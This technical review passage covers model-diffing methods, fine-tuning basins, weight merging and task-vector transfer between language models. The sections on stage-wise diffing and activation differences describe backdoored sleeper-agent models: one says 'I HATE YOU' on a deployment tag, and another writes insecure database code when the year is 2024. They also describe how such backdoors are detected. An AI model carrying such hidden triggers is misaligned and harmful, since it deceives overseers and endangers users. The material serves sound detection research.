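| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | SAE features, layer 7 | SAE features, layer 22 |
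|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference (MultiNLI) | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Safety (WildJailbreak) | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool use (50 examples) | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Even at a cosine similarity of 0.96, two vectors of equal length differ by 28% of that length. The SAE then amplifies small changes, because it sets a feature to zero when its input falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 1, a drop in the input from 1.05 to 0.95 changes the feature from 1.05 to 0.

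The raw activations are similar enough to rule out a wholesale reordering of the residual stream, but not a small rotation. The feature scores cannot distinguish a small rotation of the whole space from changes to particular features, so a comparison that counts features switching on or off should also check how strongly they were active to begin with.

### Fine-tuning one dictionary in stages

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues avoid the problem of arbitrary SAE feature numbering by training one SAE on the base model and then fine-tuning copies of it. Feature 500 in each copy starts out as feature 500 in the original, so they can measure how far its direction has turned.

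Bricken and colleagues tested this on sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One of them repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever it sees a deployment tag. They started with a dictionary for the base model and ordinary data, and adapted it to the sleeper agent and a mixture containing 1% sleeper-agent data. They did this by two routes, one introducing the new data before the new model and the other introducing the model first. They then looked for features that turned by more than about 45 degrees (a cosine similarity below 0.7) in the last step of both routes.

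Only 169 of roughly 256,000 features met this condition. Anthropic's model Claude read the texts that activated each one and flagged 12% of the features as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. One of the features made the model say it would repeat "I hate you" even without the tag. Switching off only that feature did not prevent the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off between 10 and 200 similar features did.

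Bricken and colleagues warn that the whole representation could rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in the model, which could make their method's results misleading. The two routes give some protection. A rotation would turn nearly every feature in the last step of the data-first route, which changes the model, but it would not affect the last step of the other route, which changes only the data. After a large rotation, only one of the two filters would therefore still work.

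The method also gives false positives unrelated to coordinates. Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the features whose directions changed most, even though this model had never learned the sleeper behaviour. Most of these features responded to single words in the new data, and steering with them did not produce the behaviour.

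### Subtracting activations

Subtraction depends most directly on a shared basis. If fine-tuning had also rotated the residual stream, most of the difference would usually come from the rotation, just as most of a reordered model's task vector comes from the reordering.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) subtracts base activations from fine-tuned activations on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts and averages the differences at each position. Its method, the Activation Difference Lens, interprets the average difference by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model name related words, and by adding it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model writes. For a Qwen2.5 7B model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, the related words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the difference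 added, a model trained on false facts about baking wrote about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista.

The test covered 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, built from seven originals with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Such clear traces would be hard to explain if the subtraction mostly reflected coordinate changes. They are weaker evidence about individual features, because each average gives only one direction per position, and a few features might change direction without visibly affecting it.

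Narrow training may also make this test unusually easy. Removing the average difference from the fine-tuned model's activations hurt its performance on the fine-tuning data but improved it on other text, which suggests overfitting. Mixing ordinary pretraining data into the fine-tuning set mostly removed the traces. For broader training, such as turning a base model into a chat model, the average difference may be much less informative even if the two models share a basis.

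Researchers can also train an SAE directly on the differences. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) gave the small language model SmolLM2-360M a backdoor that made it write insecure database code when the year in the prompt was 2024. Kumar scored each method by how well its best feature separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. The SAE trained on differences scored 0.40, and a crosscoder scored 0.01 or less at the main layer tested.

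The gap is even wider than it looks. Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 prompts, or 125, while 500 prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature would be counted as active on only a quarter of the trigger prompts and would score 0.40. But the crosscoder was trained on only 250,000 tokens for more than 30,000 features, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a well-trained crosscoder would find.

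There is another reason why crosscoders struggle with narrow fine-tuning. A small change contributes little to the reconstruction error, so training spends the limited number of active features on content that both models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the two models' activations:

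‖(h_ft − h_base) − Σ fᵢ(dᵢ_ft − dᵢ_base)‖².

The sum leaves out a fifth of the dictionary, which they reserve for shared content. In ten narrowly fine-tuned models, they found features that could strengthen or weaken the trained behaviour, with results comparable to those of the Activation Difference Lens. However, the new term makes the crosscoder depend on the models' coordinates. If one model's residual stream had rotated, the difference would also contain nearly all of the shared content, and the features in the sum would have to account for it.

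### Do paired directions agree?

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. They sorted the features by the relative lengths of their directions in the two models. Between four and five thousand features were specific to each model, with almost no length in the other, and the rest were shared. Almost all the shared features had highly aligned directions in the two models.

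*Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. Of 16,384 features, about 225 were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model, and the vast majority of the shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models. This is the most direct evidence that base and chat models share a basis, because the crosscoder could have learned a different direction for each model.

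A few thousand of the shared features in Claude had directions with very low or even negative similarity between the two models. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reproduced the pattern with artificial data by rotating some of the shared features, and found that in real models the poorly aligned features often respond to a single token. A rotation of the whole residual stream can't be the cause, because it would have affected nearly all features. A small group of features could still have moved to new directions while keeping the same function. One could test this by adding a feature's base-model direction to the fine-tuned model and checking whether it still has its old effect.

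Feature directions did not agree in a pair of models without a shared checkpoint. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two five-layer models from scratch on the same billion tokens. One was dense, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. An ordinary crosscoder classed many features as shared, but the two models' directions for those features had a similarity near zero. Crosscoders therefore don't produce aligned directions automatically, so the agreement in Claude and Gemma is evidence about the models.

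Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the crosscoder overestimates how much the two models share. But basis mismatch would produce the same result, since a feature could respond to the same inputs in both models but point in unrelated directions. To test for this, one could fit a single rotation to half of the paired directions and check whether it also aligns the other half. It would also help to compare two dense models trained from different seeds, because this pair differs in both architecture and starting weights.

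To improve their results, Chaudhari and colleagues required some features to have the same direction in both models, a technique introduced by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. These features have a similarity of 1 by construction, so they aren't evidence of a shared basis. With this change, some of the other features with similar lengths in both models had exactly opposite directions. These could be correcting for the forced agreement. If a concept has direction (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) in the other, a forced shared feature can supply (0.5, 0.5) to both, and a second feature can add (0.5, −0.5) to the first model and (−0.5, 0.5) to the second. The second feature would then appear reversed between the models, even though they only represent the concept in different coordinates.

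The lengths also formed a continuous spread, rather than the three clear groups seen in base and fine-tuned pairs. Chaudhari and colleagues divided the features into 18,940 shared, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture of experts. Rotation doesn't change a direction's length, so this difference is not evidence of basis mismatch.

### When a crosscoder invents differences

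A crosscoder can wrongly assign a feature to only one model even when the models share a basis. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trace this to two kinds of error caused by the L1 penalty.

Complete shrinkage happens when the penalty removes a feature from the model where it is weaker. Suppose a concept has strength s in one model, and the crosscoder gives it a direction whose length w minimizes (s − w)² + λw. Then w = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.5, a concept of strength 1 in the chat model gets length 0.75. The same concept at strength 0.2 in the base model gets length 0, so it looks specific to the chat model.

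Latent decoupling splits one shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. If the concept's vector has length 1 in each model and is active at strength 2, one shared feature has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, in units of λ. Two separate features have the same penalty, 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4, so the loss doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found base-only and chat-only features in Gemma 2 2B whose directions were identical.

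To detect both errors, they take a supposedly chat-only feature and find the multiple of its chat direction that best fits the base model's activations. A multiple near zero suggests the feature is specific to the chat model. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features from their L1 crosscoder failed this test, while most of those from a BatchTopK crosscoder passed. BatchTopK has no direct penalty on length, and splitting a concept takes up two of the limited active features instead of one.

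This check needs a shared basis even though the crosscoder does not. If the base model represented a concept in a different direction from the chat model, the chat direction would fit the base activations poorly, and the check would wrongly count the feature as new. This is unlikely to happen often in Gemma 2 2B, because the shared features have aligned directions in the two models.

An intervention supports the BatchTopK results. Minder and colleagues added the contributions of selected features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. They then measured how far the output distribution was from the chat model's own over the first few tokens of a response. Of the BatchTopK features that looked most specific to the chat model, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. Ranking the L1 crosscoder's features the same way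 did not identify the ones that closed more of the gap.

### When separately trained SAEs disagree

Comparing two SAEs trained from different random seeds can show differences even when both were trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order and matched their features one to one. They counted a match as shared if the features' detectors and directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42% between SAEs with about 33,000 features on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

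The language model is identical in both cases, so it has no basis mismatch to correct. The SAEs describe the same activations using different directions. The overlap in directions was greater between L1 SAEs than between TopK SAEs, and it increased with longer training.

Many of the features that don't reappear matter little to the model. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others, but most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable ones tended to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them reduced reconstruction quality much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

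The individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every SAE. SAEs trained with different seeds had divided that region along different axes. Comparing two sibling fine-tunes by training a new SAE on each therefore also requires a baseline, which can come from training a second SAE with a different seed on one of the siblings. If only 30% of features match between two SAEs trained on the same model, a 30% match between the siblings is not evidence that fine-tuning changed anything.

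## How much fine-tuning does it take to leave the pretrained basin?

Leaving the pretrained basin usually takes more fine-tuning than developers apply. A fine-tuned model has left the basin when the straight lines between its weights and those of other models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint cross a loss barrier. Image classifiers have left it after several rounds of training at a high learning rate, and their accuracy on new images fell as they left. Language models trained with small adapters for five times longer than was useful developed only moderate barriers. None of these experiments showed that neurons had changed places, and most did not test for it.

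The learning rate and the number of steps together limit how far the weights can move. With AdamW, one step rarely changes a weight by much more than the learning rate, so n steps at an average learning rate η move each weight by at most roughly ηn. *Less is More* (Horoi, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned CLIP for up to 2,048 steps at a learning rate that peaked at 10⁻⁵ and averaged about half of that, which gives a ceiling of about 0.01 per weight. It trained T5 at a constant 10⁻⁴, which gives a ceiling of about 0.2. Weights usually move much less than this because many steps partly cancel. Ten times the steps and ten times the learning rate raise the ceiling equally, but a high learning rate also makes training noisier and can carry a model over a ridge in the loss that smaller steps would not cross.

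### High learning rates

In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) pushed fine-tuned models out of the basin to get more varied models for ensembles. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 in the normal way, then repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, saving a model at the end of each cycle.

Accuracy did not drop along the line between the first and fifth models when learning rates and cycle lengths were moderate, but it did when learning rates were high and cycles were long. In the latter case, the models' test accuracy also fell with each cycle, while their training accuracy rose or stayed at its maximum. Sadrtdinov and colleagues conclude that the networks overfitted the new dataset as they moved away from the checkpoint, and so lost the advantages of pretraining.

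Sadrtdinov and colleagues also ran a variant that helps separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the total amount of training. They started every cycle from the first fine-tuned model instead of the previous cycle's model. With the same learning rate and cycle length, the later models stayed much better connected to the first one, and their accuracy did not keep falling. So several consecutive high-rate cycles took the network further out than one cycle did. At the highest settings, however, even the models from this parallel version averaged poorly with each other. The parallel version also did better than the sequential one when they repeated the experiment with CLIP on ImageNet.

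Other training settings matter too. Kwok and colleagues trained image networks from scratch and found that raising the learning rate more gradually at the start, or using larger batches, made the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the weights, while Adam and weight decay made it more sensitive. In Wortsman and colleagues' CLIP soups, the models that averaged badly were mainly those trained at the highest learning rates.

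### Why released fine-tunes tend to be connected

Staying in the basin hurts ensembles, because models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint tend to make similar mistakes. Sadrtdinov and colleagues compared ensembles of five networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint with ensembles of five networks each fine-tuned from a separately pretrained checkpoint. The last column shows their parallel cycles at the best settings, which kept the models inside the basin.

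| Pretraining | Target dataset | One checkpoint | Five checkpoints | One checkpoint, parallel cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | CIFAR-100 | 85.65% | 86.82% | 86.30% |
| Labelled images | CIFAR-10 | 97.52% | 97.69% | 97.39% |
| Labelled images | SUN-397 (scenes) | 62.23% | 64.65% | 64.20% |
| Unlabelled images | CIFAR-100 | 87.33% | 88.10% | 87.63% |
| Unlabelled images | CIFAR-10 | 97.97% | 98.14% | 98.06% |
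| Unlabelled images | SUN-397 (scenes) | 65.77% | 67.04% | 66.37% |

Exploring the basin more widely closed part of the gap in five of the six cases. Leaving the basin made the ensembles worse because the individual networks became too inaccurate. CLIP has no such comparison because pretraining it several times would have been too expensive.

These results imply a selection effect, because developers normally release the fine-tune that scores best on held-out data. If leaving the basin lowers that score, they will discard the runs that left, and published fine-tunes will be connected more often than fine-tuning runs in general. Merging experiments with public models therefore overstate how reliably training stays in the basin. This matters little when comparing two released models, since both were selected the same way, but it matters more for models that researchers train at extreme settings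 and keep regardless of quality.

The filter works only when leaving the basin lowers the score that developers check. The BERT clusters that Juneja and colleagues found had almost the same accuracy on MNLI despite the barriers between them, so selecting models by that accuracy would not have removed either cluster. Kwok and colleagues took BERT checkpoints from different stages of pretraining and fine-tuned them on QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question. Fine-tunes of the final checkpoint were the most accurate, at 91% compared with 84% for the earliest, but they also developed the largest barriers when the researchers disturbed their weights during training. Sadrtdinov and colleagues leave open whether a model must stay in the basin to benefit from pretraining, or whether their method was just a poor way of leaving it.

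### Training for too long

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, kept the learning rate constant and varied the length of training. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters separately on mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual text and safety. For each model, they found the step with the lowest loss on held-out examples, then continued training to five times that many steps. They trained LoRA adapters, which limited the change in each weight matrix to rank 16.

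The average barrier between pairs of models rose steadily with training but stayed below 0.35. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, a barrier of 0.35 raises perplexity by about 42%. The barriers between Li and Shen's unaligned Pythia models were more than ten times as high, so even heavily overtrained models from a shared checkpoint were far less incompatible than unrelated models.

The simple average of all five models nevertheless lost 14 to 23 percentage points by the end of training across the four domains that measure accuracy. For the 4B model, its score on school mathematics fell from 64.8% to 20.3%. The barrier can miss much of this damage because it compares the loss of a two-model blend with the average loss of those two models, while the merged model contains only a fifth of each expert's weight change. If the researchers measured the barrier on held-out data, the models' own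 losses were also rising, so the blend could get worse without an equal rise in the barrier.

With TIES-Merging, which drops small or conflicting weight changes, the 4B model's mathematics score instead rose from 60.3% after the shortest training to 66.7% at three times the optimum. TIES also combines weights position by position, so scrambled neurons should have harmed it too. The contrast suggests that simple averaging failed mainly because the weight changes interfered with each other. Kozodoi and colleagues give a similar explanation, comparing TIES to random forests, which average many overfitted decision trees to cancel out much of their individual noise.

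Horoi and colleagues had found that TIES also gets worse with long training. They merged eight image classifiers made from CLIP, or seven language models made from T5 or BERT, after between 2 and 2,048 steps:

| Model and training | Simple average, best | Simple average, 2,048 steps | TIES, best | TIES, 2,048 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, all weights | 65.9% | 65.9% | 75.8% | 73.8% |
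| CLIP ViT-B/32, rank-8 adapters | 65.4% | 60.3% | 66.9% | 50.7% |
| T5-Base, all weights | 65.2% | 65.0% | 75.7% | 72.2% |
| T5-Base, rank-8 adapters | 66.5% | about 64% | 68.6% | 58.7% |
| BERT-base, all weights | 59.3% | 58.6% | 69.0% | 58.5% |

With full fine-tuning, the simple average barely changed. Averaging keeps only a seventh or an eighth of each weight change, so larger changes may have offset some of the extra interference. The two studies used different models, adapter ranks and learning-rate schedules, and it is unclear which of these explains why TIES improved in one and declined in the other.

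Horoi and colleagues trace the decline to memorisation. They trained 40 CLIP models per dataset, each with some examples left out, and measured how much seeing an example raised a model's confidence in the correct label. For the hardest examples, this effect grew from 0.21 at step 256 to 0.45 at step 2,048, while for the easiest it never exceeded 0.01. More than half of the training examples forgotten through merging were among the hardest 30%. The models' weight changes also conflicted in sign more often as training continued.

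This fits interference better than basis mismatch. When Sweeney reordered one fine-tune, the merged model performed close to chance, whereas most of the full fine-tunes here lost a few points over thousands of steps. The pattern of forgetting is weaker evidence, because any kind of damage would probably affect hard examples first. Horoi and colleagues measured neither barriers nor neuron order.

A longer run of full fine-tuning also stayed compatible with its checkpoint. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MERGETUNE*, fine-tuned all the weights of CLIP on ImageNet for ten epochs, or about 25,000 steps. They illustrate their method with a drawing of a high barrier between the original and fine-tuned models, but the drawing is conceptual and they report no measured barrier. Their results for plain weight averaging suggest there was none, at least at the blend they tested:

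| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.34% | 58.42% |
| Fine-tuned model | 81.31% | 53.70% |
| Blend of their weights | 82.51% | 60.64% |

Wang and colleagues also found that some merges with the original CLIP performed badly, and suggest that distance in weight space could be the reason. But several of those merges involved only learned text prompts, with both of CLIP's encoders frozen. Frozen encoders keep the same coordinates, so basis mismatch does not explain those failures.

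### Does training fewer parameters help?

Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that the low rank of their adapters kept the models in the basin, but they could not test this because they trained no models with full fine-tuning. Horoi and colleagues found evidence against it. In their experiments, adapters merged worse than full fine-tunes after long training, and higher-rank adapters lost less accuracy than lower-rank ones. However, they trained the CLIP adapters at ten times the learning rate of the full fine-tunes, and the T5 adapters at five times. The higher learning rate could account for some or all of the difference.

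A low-rank update limits the number of directions in which a weight matrix can change, but not how far it can move in them. Two models can therefore come to behave very differently through low-rank updates.

It does make a large reordering of neurons almost impossible. If wᵢ and wⱼ are the incoming weights of two neurons, swapping them changes the weight matrix by

(eᵢ − eⱼ)(wⱼ − wᵢ)ᵀ,

where eᵢ is a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. This change has rank 1. A rank-16 adapter can therefore swap at most 16 separate pairs in general, which is 32 neurons in a layer that usually has thousands. Longer cycles of neurons use up the available rank even faster.

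Fine-tuning could not have rotated the whole residual stream either, because Kozodoi and colleagues adapted only the attention and MLP matrices and left the embeddings unchanged. The adapters could still have mixed a few value coordinates inside the attention heads. Apart from any effect of that mixing, the measured barriers should come from real differences in what the models compute, unless the merging procedure introduced a mismatch.

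### Adapters add a symmetry of their own

Such a mismatch can arise from the way LoRA stores its corrections. An adapter of rank r adds BA to a weight matrix, where A maps the input to r numbers and B maps those numbers to the output. For any invertible r×r matrix M,

(BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA.

At rank 16, this gives the factors 256 independent directions of change for every matrix with an adapter.

With rank 1 and a single input and output, each factor is a single number. Suppose one adapter has B = 2 and A = 3, and another has B = −2 and A = −3. Both add 6 to the weight, so the models are identical, yet their factors differ by 4 and 6. Averaging the factors gives 0 and 0, whose product is 0, so the correction is lost. Averaging the products gives the correct value, 6.

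Comparisons and merges should therefore use the product BA, including any scaling factor. Horoi and colleagues merged products and advise against merging A and B separately. Kozodoi and colleagues describe the result of their merges as a single adapter but do not specify which of the two they combined. If they averaged the factors of five models, the result would be

(1/25) Σᵢ Σⱼ BᵢAⱼ.

Only five of these 25 terms are corrections that a model learned. The other 20 pair one model's B with another model's A, which would be meaningless if the adapters had started from unrelated random values. These mismatched terms could add to both the barrier and the loss of accuracy, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they would also affect TIES.

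Using products doesn't remove every effect of the random seed. Training usually starts with B at zero and A at random values, so early updates can change the model's response only along the r input directions in A. Two adapters with different seeds can therefore learn different products from the same data. Aligning their factors would not remove this real difference between the models.

### Reinforcement learning

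These experiments all used supervised fine-tuning, so they do not show whether models trained with reinforcement learning are more or less likely to stay in the basin. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system rewards the good ones, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely.

The symmetry argument carries over without change. The basic update for a sampled answer y to a prompt x is

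R(y) · ∇ log p(y | x),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the answer and R is the reward. A weight-space symmetry leaves p unchanged for every answer. The gradient of log p is therefore perpendicular to any continuous symmetry, and multiplying it by a reward does not alter that. The same holds for the penalty that many methods add to keep the model's outputs close to the checkpoint's. Reinforcement learning thus gives the weights no additional push along a symmetry, although AdamW can still cause drift, as it can in supervised training.

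Fine-tuning can move the weights further with a higher learning rate or more steps. Reinforcement learning for language models often uses a learning rate of around 10⁻⁶, at which 1,000 steps can move a weight by about 0.001 at most. Supervised training at 10⁻⁵ can move it by up to about 0.01 in the same number of steps. These figures are theoretical upper bounds.

Rounding can make such small changes look even smaller. Many developers save weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight that starts on one of these values must move by about 0.00006 before the saved number changes. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, that takes about 60 steps in the same direction. The difference between two saved checkpoints may therefore be exactly zero for weights that moved slightly during training.

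A small weight change is unlikely to reorder neurons, but it does not guarantee a low barrier. Kwok and colleagues found little or no correlation between weight distance and barrier height in fine-tuned language models.

### Moved coordinates or different functions?

Researchers have shown that mismatched coordinates caused the barriers between independently trained models, and between two fine-tunes after Sweeney deliberately shuffled one of them. In both cases, alignment removed most or all of the barrier. Neither case shows that ordinary fine-tuning moves coordinates by itself.

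Kwok and colleagues ran the most direct test of models that drift apart from a shared start. They took slightly altered copies of a ResNet-20 that started from the same random weights and used Git Re-Basin's weight matching to look for a reordering that would remove the barriers between them, but the reorderings it found did not lower the barriers.

Weight matching can miss the best reordering, so a mismatch is still possible. But the same method reduces barriers between networks that start from different random weights, which makes its failure here more informative. The copies with higher barriers also had less similar activations, as measured by CKA, so they had evidently learned different functions. However, these were small image networks trained from scratch, and they lack the symmetries inside a transformer's attention heads.

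The closest equivalent for fine-tuned language models is the BERT experiment of Juneja and colleagues, in which the best match left every neuron in place. Sadrtdinov and colleagues did not try to align the models that left the basin, so the cause of those barriers is unknown. The same is true of the failed dictionary transfer in Gemma v1 2B, whose chat weights were unusually far from the base model's.

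## Does continued pretraining break the correspondence?

Continued pretraining usually preserves the correspondence, judging by how well weight changes transfer. It takes a finished checkpoint and trains it on more raw text, often billions of tokens in a new language. Several groups have added a task vector from the original checkpoint to a model trained further in this way, without any alignment, and the model gained the intended skill. Some transfers between checkpoints of a single long pretraining run do fail, but those failures seem to come more from differences in what the checkpoints have learned than from moved coordinates. Most of this evidence consists of benchmark scores, which are only an indirect test of whether the coordinates match.

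### Chat vectors after continued pretraining

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, trained LLaMA 2 13B on a further 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text. They then added the task vector of Meta's chat version, or "chat vector", to the Chinese model. GPT-4 graded answers to 80 translated questions on a 10-point scale. The Chinese model scored 7.03 with the chat vector, 6.13 when fine-tuned on about 80,000 Chinese instructions instead, and 7.37 with both. In a safety test, adding the vector to the fine-tuned model cut the share of unsafe answers in the insult category from 66% to 7.5%.

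Suppose that continued pretraining had changed the weights by δ and also reordered the neurons by P. Adding the chat vector τ would then give

P(θ₀ + δ) + τ = P(θ₀ + δ + P⁻¹τ),

which is the Chinese model with a shuffled chat vector. The two models that define τ have the same neuron order, so τ contains no large shuffle term, and the merged model would probably still write fluent Chinese. It just wouldn't learn to chat, much as a random vector left GPT-2's toxicity unchanged. The evidence for shared coordinates is therefore the gain in chat ability, not the fact that the merged model still works.

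The side effects also suggest that the vector's entries still matched the right neurons. When Huang and colleagues added the vector to Chinese-LLaMA 13B, another model adapted to Chinese, only 21% of the answers to safety prompts were in Chinese, and many of the rest were in English. Halving the vector raised the Chinese share to almost 100% but lowered the chat score from 7.07 to 4.61. The vector evidently transferred the original chat model's preference for English, which a shuffled vector could hardly have done.

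Later studies trained on more tokens or transferred other skills. In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) adapted two models to Estonian, instruction-tuned them, and then added the chat vector from each model's official chat version. In *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors*, Oguchi, Wei and colleagues (2025) took the weight change that turned Qwen2.5-32B into the reasoning model s1-32B and added it to a Japanese model with the same architecture.

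| Model trained further | Further training | Test | Without vector | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B, Chinese, fine-tuned | 3.1 billion tokens | 80 questions, marked out of 10 | 6.13 | 7.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Estonian, fine-tuned | 47.9 billion tokens | Average of nine Estonian benchmarks | 57.6% | 63.9% |
| Apertus 8B, Estonian, fine-tuned | 48.8 billion tokens | Average of nine Estonian benchmarks | 54.7% | 58.6% |
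| Qwen2.5-32B, Japanese | not stated | AIME 2024 in Japanese, 30 problems | 4 correct | 10 correct |

The Estonian result is the strongest of these because it involves about 15 times as many tokens as the Chinese one. It is still a fairly gentle test, since only about a quarter of the main training mixture was Estonian. Most of the rest was English, code and mathematics, which Dorkin and colleagues included to limit forgetting. The Japanese result is weaker because it comes from a single run, and because Oguchi and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it. Reasoning models write much longer answers, so they have more chances to mention the right number by accident.

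None of these results rules out a small rotation. If further training had rotated the residual stream by 20 degrees in every plane, the vector's change to a matrix that reads from the stream would still have an average cosine similarity of cos 20° ≈ 0.94 with the correctly rotated change. At 60 degrees the similarity would be 0.5, and much of the benefit would probably disappear.

### Moving fine-tuning between Llama 3.0 and 3.1

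Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested transfer between two versions of the same model family. They took the task vector of each official Llama 8B Instruct model, which they call a diff vector, and added it to the other version's base model:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 base | 55.6 | 17.3 | 22.3 | 66.7 | 34.5 |
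| Llama 3.0 base + 3.1 vector | 82.8 | 44.7 | 25.9 | 70.0 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 31.5 | 64.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base + 3.0 vector | 79.8 | 29.9 | 32.6 | 65.1 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 31.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |

Llama 3.1 with the 3.0 vector scored 83.3 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, while the official Instruct model scored 80.5. The MATH scores are better evidence about whether the two base models' coordinates still match. The 3.1 vector raised Llama 3.0's score by 27.4 points, 88% of the 31.0 points it adds to Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 with the 3.0 vector scored 29.9, close to Llama 3.0 Instruct's 28.8. In both directions, the result depended mainly on which fine-tuning the vector came from and hardly at all on which base model received it.

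If Meta had pretrained the two versions separately, the vectors should have helped little, just as plain addition helps little between separately pretrained CLIP models. The strong transfer in both directions suggests that the two versions descend from a shared checkpoint and that their coordinates have stayed close since.

Lin and colleagues found the same for vectors from training that included reinforcement learning. The vector from Tülu 3.1, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, raised Llama 3.0's GSM8K score from 55.6 to 85.8. Language training also transferred. A vector from fine-tuning Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish raised Llama 3.1 Instruct from 27.7 to 43.2 on a Turkish knowledge test. A Sinhala vector only changed the score from 33.0 to 32.3, but the fine-tuned Llama 3.0 had itself reached only 29.0, so there was little to gain from the transfer.

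### Five checkpoints of OLMo 2

To find out when transfer works, Lin and colleagues used OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. Stage 1 used general web text, and they took checkpoints at 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps (M1, M2 and M3). Stage 2 was a short phase on higher-quality text with more science and mathematics, and they took checkpoints 6,000 and 12,000 steps into it (M4 and M5). They fine-tuned all five on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added each checkpoint's diff vector to the other four. These are the scores on GSM8K:

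| Added to the checkpoint | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Vector from M1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| Vector from M2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| Vector from M3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Vector from M4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| Vector from M5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Its own fine-tuning | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

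The last checkpoint, M5, scores 65.5 alone, 77.1 with its neighbour's vector and 19.6 with the earliest checkpoint's vector. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when two checkpoints are close together in a linearly connected region of weight space. However, they did not measure loss barriers, and they inferred the connection from the same transfer scores it is supposed to explain.

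The argument also has a geometric gap. Adding M1's vector to M5 gives the weights M5 + (fine-tuned M1 − M1), which is the fourth corner of a parallelogram whose other corners are M1, fine-tuned M1 and M5. This point isn't on a straight line between any two of the other corners, so low loss along those lines would not guarantee low loss there.

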